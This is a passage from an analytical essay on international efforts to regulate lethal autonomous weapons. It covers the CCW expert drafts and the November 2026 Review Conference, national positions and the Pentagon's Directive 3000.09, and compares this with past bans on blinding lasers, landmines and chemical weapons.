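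The December 2025 draft defined lethal autonomous weapons in much the usual way, but it added that a weapon still counts as one if a person sets the parameters of the target, so the definition covers the drone. Besides its prohibitions, the draft said states "should" limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, make sure people can deactivate the weapon in time, and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission.

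One of these measures restricted the weapons to targeting "military objects". That would probably have ruled out targeted killing by drone, since a person is not an object, but by July the measure was no longer in the draft.

On 3 September, the chair removed another provision, which said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the transcript of that day's session in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and that changing it to "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the removal.

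Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists other losses and attributes them to certain states, including Russia and the United States. The final text no longer mentions ethics, the design and development of weapons, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also covers only humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law in general. That would matter if a police force bought the drone, because human rights law governs policing.

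The text still restricts weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and affirms that compliance requires human judgment and control. Accepting the word "control" was a concession by the United States. In March its delegation had refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). But Italy's delegate later said that people exercise the agreed control "directly or indirectly". If indirect control is enough, the officer who marked out the area and wrote the target description may already have exercised it.

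### One objection is enough

The CCW dates from 1980 and works through separate protocols, each restricting a kind of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one government can block a treaty or hold up the timetable or the rules of procedure. The most recent protocol is from 2003.

No protocol binds a state that has not agreed to it. The United States and Russia could therefore let other states negotiate one, decline to join, and keep their current legal freedom. Their resistance makes more sense if they expect a treaty to affect them anyway by making the weapons disreputable. India's delegate more or less expressed this concern at a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*: "Stigmatization of emerging technologies should be avoided."

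The UN General Assembly, by contrast, decides by majority vote. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in one of its committees for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on these weapons. Five voted against it (the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea) and nine abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A year earlier, 156 had supported a milder resolution, with the United States and Russia against it and China abstaining. Such resolutions are recommendations and do not bind the CCW.

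The number 163 also overstates support for a treaty, because the resolution did not say that the instrument had to be binding. Narrower counts are more informative. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch put the number at 76, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. By the middle of the November conference, the campaign had counted 98 states, about half of the world's governments, under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news site Jurist makes a weaker claim, describing the same 98 as "supporting or open to" a binding instrument.

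### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference that would decide what to do with the experts' text met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 that would end with a draft protocol. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject at the conference, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028.

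The talks ended on Saturday 21 November with a two-year mandate for the expert group to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. The parties will decide only after that whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and diplomats spent the last night arguing over a few words, finishing after four in the morning, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report.

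Julien Thöni, the conference's Swiss president, told AFP that some governments had also rejected the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). He called the result a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and an unnamed diplomat from a pro-treaty country said the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

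That judgement seems fair. A group that had been told to write "elements" will now write an instrument, and it has a deadline. But the same governments gave up very little in 2026 and can block the text in 2028.

The United States wants voluntary norms. In September it asked for a multi-year mandate, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how each country applies the law. Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions and would leave the "specific forms and methods" of human control to each state. Israel also opposed binding rules. China has said since at least 2024 that it would support a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", meaning once everyone agrees on definitions and scope. The experts' agreement on a definition in September removes one of China's reasons to wait.

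European states took different positions. Austria pressed hardest, warning that another mandate just to talk would settle nothing. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. France said the mandate "could be" one for negotiations and offered to work on any version that everyone could accept. Britain asked only for a way forward with broad support.

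Supporters of a treaty could negotiate among themselves outside the CCW, as governments did over landmines. Some observers and former military officials think they should prepare for this. Panama raised a less drastic option, Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol, though that conference would probably work by consensus too. South Africa, which wants negotiations, argued against moving the talks elsewhere because the CCW includes the main military powers. A treaty without the United States, Russia, China and Israel would be stricter and quicker to write, but it would not bind the countries that have done most to develop these weapons.

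### The case that existing law is enough

American officials argue that existing humanitarian law already limits autonomous weapons, an argument their critics sometimes underrate. That law applies to every weapon, including those that did not exist when states wrote the rules. An officer who releases an autonomous drone over a village where he cannot tell fighters from farmers already violates the rule of distinction. The rules on precautions and on excessive harm to civilians also bind him. Many states must review the legality of new weapons before using them, and a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians fails that review.

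The officials also doubt that one standard of control could fit every weapon. A gun that defends a base against incoming drones has only seconds to fire and endangers few civilians. An explosive drone circling over a city has more time but endangers far more people. A rule strict enough for the drone could keep the gun from firing in time, and loosening the rule to suit the gun would leave too little control over the drone. So the United States prefers the word "appropriate", which lets the required judgment vary with the weapon and the mission.

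The law already holds commanders responsible for the attacks they order. If a treaty made technical control of the machine the main test, a commander who had a stop button might claim to have done his duty even if his decision to launch was careless.

Not everyone would obey a new rule. An army that followed it could lose to one that did not, and the violation might never be discovered, as the uncertainty over the Kargu-2 in Libya suggests. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons could make it easier to comply with humanitarian law. If it is right, an early ban might keep armies from using weapons that would spare civilians.

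### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty accept that humanitarian law applies, but argue that its rules require judgements about particular people at a particular moment, and that the states that wrote them assumed a person would be there to make those judgements. The officer with the drone makes one judgement before the launch, and it has to cover everyone who enters the area during the next three hours. The rules do not specify whether one judgement may cover three hours, or three days.

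Each government now answers such questions for itself. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Governments also review their own weapons, usually in secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a review was serious. A treaty could set limits on time, area and type of target, which would at least give other governments something specific to ask about.

The flexible standard has no minimum either. In *Human Responsibility Retained*, Mako and Aasim Al-Thani mostly explain the American position sympathetically, but they treat reports of twenty-second checks in Gaza, which the Israeli army disputes, as a warning. If the reports are accurate, human judgment can shrink to almost nothing under pressure without any change in the rules. They conclude that the American approach needs minimum review procedures and tighter control over high-risk functions, which is close to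 what many treaty supporters want.

The ICRC and others also object on ethical grounds to letting a sensor reading determine whether a person is killed, even if the machine were as accurate as a soldier. Existing law does not address that objection, and the September text no longer refers to ethics.

Some of the American objections apply only to a stricter treaty than anyone has drafted. Mako and Al-Thani suggest that a rigid rule on human control could force operators to steer everything by hand, but the December draft asked only for limits on where, when and against what a weapon operates. The objection that one standard cannot fit all weapons is strong against a treaty that relies entirely on the phrase "meaningful human control", but weak against the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, which would still let a ship's gun shoot down missiles automatically.

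Violations of existing law are as hard to detect as violations of the proposed limits would be. A government that cannot tell whether a rival's drone chose its own target also cannot tell whether anyone took the precautions the law already requires.

Existing law, with honest reviews, may well be enough for weapons aimed at missiles, ships and tanks. The case for a specific ban is stronger for weapons that target people, because the most important facts, such as whether a man has just decided to surrender, emerge after the officer has made his only decision. Another reason is that governments interpreted the flexible term "imminence" for themselves and steadily widened it, and "appropriate" would be at least as easy to stretch.

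### The Pentagon's own rule

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, sets American policy on these weapons. Under it, commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any attack. Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and lawyers must review them. The directive also requires senior officials to approve most weapons that would select and attack targets on their own, both before development and before use.

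The directive does not require a person to approve each target, and it does not ban weapons that attack people. The armed-person drone could therefore satisfy it if officials decided that choosing the area, the time and the target description was enough human judgment for that mission. They might refuse, especially for a populated area, but the directive leaves the decision to them.

In May 2026, the Lieber Institute still treated the 2023 version as the basis of American policy. It is an internal policy, like the rules on drone strikes that each president rewrote, so the department can change it without asking Congress or other countries.

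### What Washington and Beijing reportedly agreed

In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi discussed artificial intelligence in Shenzhen. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included such an agreement.

Even a written version of that sentence would settle little, because a person was involved in releasing the drone. To forbid it, the two governments would have to say which decision needs a human and when, which their diplomats in Geneva have failed to agree on. The understanding could still be a useful starting point, because both countries can block a treaty and each cites the other as a reason to keep developing these weapons.

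### Companies that sell to the military

Some proposed limits come from the companies that supply the software. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon rejected the extra restrictions and insisted on access for "any lawful use". Anthropic's rival OpenAI then reached an agreement that referred to the government's existing policy requirements for human control, according to the Lieber Institute.

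The Pentagon's objection has some merit. Voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and a military has reason to worry if a company it depends on can decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. But the company has no duty to sell a product for a purpose it considers dangerous, and it may know better than the buyer how often the product makes mistakes.

A company's refusal is a weak safeguard when another company will take the work, as Palantir did when Google left Project Maven in 2018. The phrase "any lawful use" also raises the same dispute as in Geneva, because the American government holds that the law contains no general ban on autonomous weapons. An agreement that relies on existing policy may offer no more protection than the policy does, and Directive 3000.09 could permit the drone.

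Anthropic's proposed restriction would have forbidden it, but would not have covered the use of the company's model in the war against Iran, where a person approved each strike.

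## Weapons bans that held and weapons bans that weakened

Anyone who forecasts the fate of limits on autonomous weapons from targeted killing alone will almost certainly predict failure, because the norm against targeted killing gave way. Secrecy, legal terms that could be stretched and the silence of allies helped the practice spread. To judge whether these conditions caused the norm to fail, we also need to know whether other norms survived them.

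Campaigners make a mistake when they cite only treaties that worked. The bans on blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and chemical weapons are a better mix, since the laser ban has hardly been tested, five states have left the mine ban, and the chemical weapons ban remains in force despite repeated violations. Three cases are too few to estimate how often bans hold. They also leave out weapons that nobody has managed to ban, such as depleted uranium ammunition, so they probably make bans look easier to achieve than they are.

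| Ban | Useful to major powers beforehand | Can outsiders see a breach? | What the rule names | What violators paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Hardly | The injury, but not the designer's intention | An object, defined by what it is designed to do | No proven violator |
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Yes | Usually, because mines stay in the ground | An object, defined by what sets it off | Criticism |
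| Chemical weapons (1993) | Less than they once were | Often, but not always who did it | Any toxic chemical, defined by its purpose | Anything from almost nothing to missile strikes |

### Blinding lasers

By the 1980s armies used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A beam that burns out a tank's sights can also burn the eyes of the soldier looking through them, and some governments found that effect attractive. Sweden and Switzerland began to seek a ban on blinding lasers in 1986. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) describes how the ICRC won governments over with expertise rather than publicity, holding four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. Defenders of the weapons argued that blinding a soldier was better than killing him. Opponents answered that the damage was permanent and untreatable, and that blinded veterans would need lifelong care.

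The United States went from opposing a ban on blinding weapons to leading the campaign for a narrow one. France and Germany wanted to prohibit deliberate blinding by any means, while the United States and Britain wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to blind permanently. The American version prevailed in a closed meeting, and in October 1995 the members of the CCW adopted it as a protocol. It remains the only outright weapons ban they have negotiated.

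The protocol bans states from using or transferring such lasers, but not from making them. It also does not cover lasers that dazzle people temporarily, attack sensors or blind someone by accident. In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of pointing a military-grade laser at one of its vessels and briefly blinding some of the crew. China said its sailors had only been measuring the vessel's distance and speed. Even if the Philippine account is accurate, the protocol probably did not forbid this, because the crew recovered their sight.

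Nobody has publicly proved that an army has used a blinding laser since the 1995 ban. That is a good record, but it is weak evidence that a ban can stop armies from using a weapon they want, because they saw little military need for blinding lasers and kept every other kind of laser.

### Landmines

Anti-personnel mines were much harder to ban, because most armies considered them indispensable. The same conference that banned blinding lasers only tightened the rules on mines, so Canada invited governments that wanted a complete ban to negotiate outside the CCW. Only states that supported the ban had full voting rights, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. China, India and Russia stayed away, while the United States took part but tried to weaken the text. After 14 months of talks, 122 countries signed the treaty in December 1997.

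The Mine Ban Treaty worked better than its critics expected. More than fifty countries had once made antipersonnel mines. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (ICBL-CMC, 2025), the annual report of the main campaign coalition, listed twelve that still made them or had not ruled out doing so. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively producing or developing them. Treaty members had destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

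The ban also influenced some countries that never joined. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States made no new anti-personnel mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and exported none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Russia and Myanmar continued to use them.

Casualty figures are a poorer guide to the strength of the ban. The Associated Press's *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 10 per cent more than the year before. Casualties in Myanmar, the worst-affected country, fell slightly, from 2,029 to 1,891. Syria accounted for most of the increase, because civilians were returning to contaminated land after the war. Neither country had joined the treaty, so the rise is weak evidence about whether members still respect it.

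### The withdrawals of 2025

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty. They cited Russia's aggression and their forces' need for "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, 2025). Finland's prime minister announced similar plans two weeks later, although he said his country faced no immediate military threat.

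The treaty lets a member leave six months after giving notice, unless it is at war. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. No humanitarian disarmament treaty had lost so many members before. Lebanon joined in the meantime, so the treaty had 162 members by the middle of 2026.

Generals had not been asking to leave the mine ban treaty. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces said that his country had far more efficient and modern weapons than mines. In December 2024, three months before the ministers' statement, the commander of Estonia's forces told a parliamentary committee that there was no current need to leave. The Finnish military wrote in 2022 that it did not consider anti-personnel mines a critical capability.

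The ministers still had a serious argument. Russia had laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, and if it had attacked one of the five withdrawing states, the treaty would have bound only the defenders. But Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty and criticised the withdrawals. Its border is short and Arctic, so the comparison is imperfect, but Norway's decision suggests that the Russian threat did not make leaving inevitable. Finland and Poland had joined late, in 2012.

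The five countries faced few consequences for leaving. At least 22 members expressed deep concern, more than 80,000 Europeans signed a petition, and the members' meeting that December recorded its "regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. ICBL-CMC called the reaction "relatively muted". Finland now plans to make a million mines (Newdick, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*, 2026), almost nine times the 115,000 that clearance teams destroyed in 2025 (MAG, *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now*, 2026).

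Ukraine could not lawfully leave the treaty because it was at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the treaty does not allow. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) notes that several members lodged objections with the UN. The December meeting rejected the suspension. The campaign's 2026 report found that Ukraine had been using mines, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Global landmine casualties hit a five-year high, driven by Myanmar, Syria* (2026). No member seems to have penalized Ukraine, and few governments wanted to punish a country for how it resisted an invasion.

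The United States also loosened its policy on mines. On 2 December 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the geographical limits on their use and let senior commanders decide where to lay self-deactivating mines.

The mine ban has therefore weakened differently from the limits on targeted killing. American lawyers could widen "imminence" in secret memos while maintaining that they respected the rule. The mine ban's definition was clear, so the five governments could not plausibly argue that a mine set off by a footstep fell outside it. They had to leave the treaty publicly, which meant taking the question to their parliaments, notifying the UN and waiting six months.

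### Chemical weapons

The ban on chemical weapons failed badly before it grew stronger. A 1925 protocol prohibited their use in war, but Iraq used them repeatedly against Iran in the 1980s, and other governments did little about it. Governments responded later with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which also prohibits making and keeping the weapons. It has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

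The United States and Russia had stockpiled tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons. But by the 1990s their generals saw these weapons as dangerous to store and of limited use against troops with masks and protective suits, and both countries had nuclear weapons. Giving up chemical weapons was therefore easier than the size of the stockpiles suggests. By July 2023 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

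Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their chemical weapons stocks and certain chemical plants, which inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit. The convention counts any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it appears on a list, unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and amount suited to that purpose. A waterworks may therefore keep chlorine to treat water, but nobody may put it in a bomb. Police may use tear gas on rioters, but the convention bans it as a method of warfare.

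Syria tested the ban on chemical weapons most severely. In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia that Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrender its chemical weapons. International teams removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the Syrian government had hidden part of its programme. Its aircraft later dropped chlorine on several towns, and a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 killed dozens of people.

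After the Khan Shaykhun attack, the United States fired 59 missiles at a Syrian airbase, and a year later it struck Syria again with Britain and France. Russia used its Security Council veto to end the inquiry that had blamed Syria. In June 2018 OPCW members voted by a large majority to let the organisation identify perpetrators. They could do this because, unlike CCW members, they can outvote objectors. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. President Bashar al-Assad nevertheless stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

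These penalties were late and uneven, and the air strikes were legally doubtful, since the Security Council had not authorised them and they were not self-defence. But Syria and Russia consistently denied the gas attacks or accused rebels of staging them. Neither argued that a government fighting terrorists should be free to use gas. Israel and the United States, by contrast, came to defend targeted killing openly.

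Two poisonings in England suggest that the choice of weapon affects the reaction even when the target is one person. In 2006 Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer, died in London of poisoning with radioactive polonium, which is not a chemical weapon under the convention. Britain expelled four Russian diplomats. In March 2018 Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy who survived, and more than twenty countries expelled over a hundred Russian diplomats. Relations with Russia had worsened a great deal by then, so the nerve agent cannot explain the whole difference.

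The ban has not stopped every use since then. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using a choking agent against Ukrainian troops, which Russia denied. Washington responded mainly with sanctions. Still, unpunished violations do not always lead to more, since governments built their strongest rules on chemical weapons after a decade of failing to enforce the old ones.

### A borrowed template

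Rosert and Sauer concluded that the campaign against autonomous weapons had copied the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines too closely. Like the opponents of mines, campaigners against autonomous weapons argued that the weapons could not tell civilians from fighters. They sought to ban a category of weapon, first within the CCW and perhaps later outside it.

They see several reasons why this fits poorly:

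- Autonomy is a function that an army can add to almost any weapon and switch on or off, so it does not mark out a category.
- From the outside, an autonomous drone may look the same as one that a pilot is flying.
- Mines tear off limbs and lasers blind, but autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury that campaigners could photograph.
- Better software may answer the complaint that the weapons are indiscriminate. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, warn that the argument makes such weapons acceptable once they can distinguish well enough.

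They recommended arguing from human dignity, asking for a duty to keep human control rather than a ban, and persuading CCW members to decide by majority vote. The campaign had already begun to ask for such a duty, and the experts' text of September 2026 kept that idea. Since 2020, however, the CCW has adopted neither the argument from dignity nor majority voting.

Some of their other objections are now dated. They thought the 30 CCW members that supported a ban in 2020 were too few to move the talks to another forum. Support for a binding instrument is now much wider, though the main military powers still withhold theirs. The campaign has also departed from the template by staying in Geneva. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* notes that opponents of landmines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed attempt there.

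Campaigners have published little direct reply to Rosert and Sauer. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide to campaigning in difficult times, recommends that campaigners adapt their methods while keeping their principles. The best answer may come from the mine treaty, which defines a mine by what sets it off, not by its appearance. The treaty allows a Claymore, which sprays steel balls, if a soldier detonates it but bans it if a tripwire does. Governments have therefore already banned one function of a weapon while keeping the weapon for other uses, and the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of people follows the same approach.

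The comparison with earlier bans is a better guide to wording a ban on autonomous weapons than to enforcing one. An investigator can find a tripwire, and OPCW inspectors can take samples at a factory, but an army could change a drone's targeting software overnight and change it back before anyone inspected it. Rosert and Sauer's comparison cannot show how much this difficulty of inspection matters, because both of the earlier campaigns they chose ended in a treaty. They acknowledge that their method cannot rank the causes of success.
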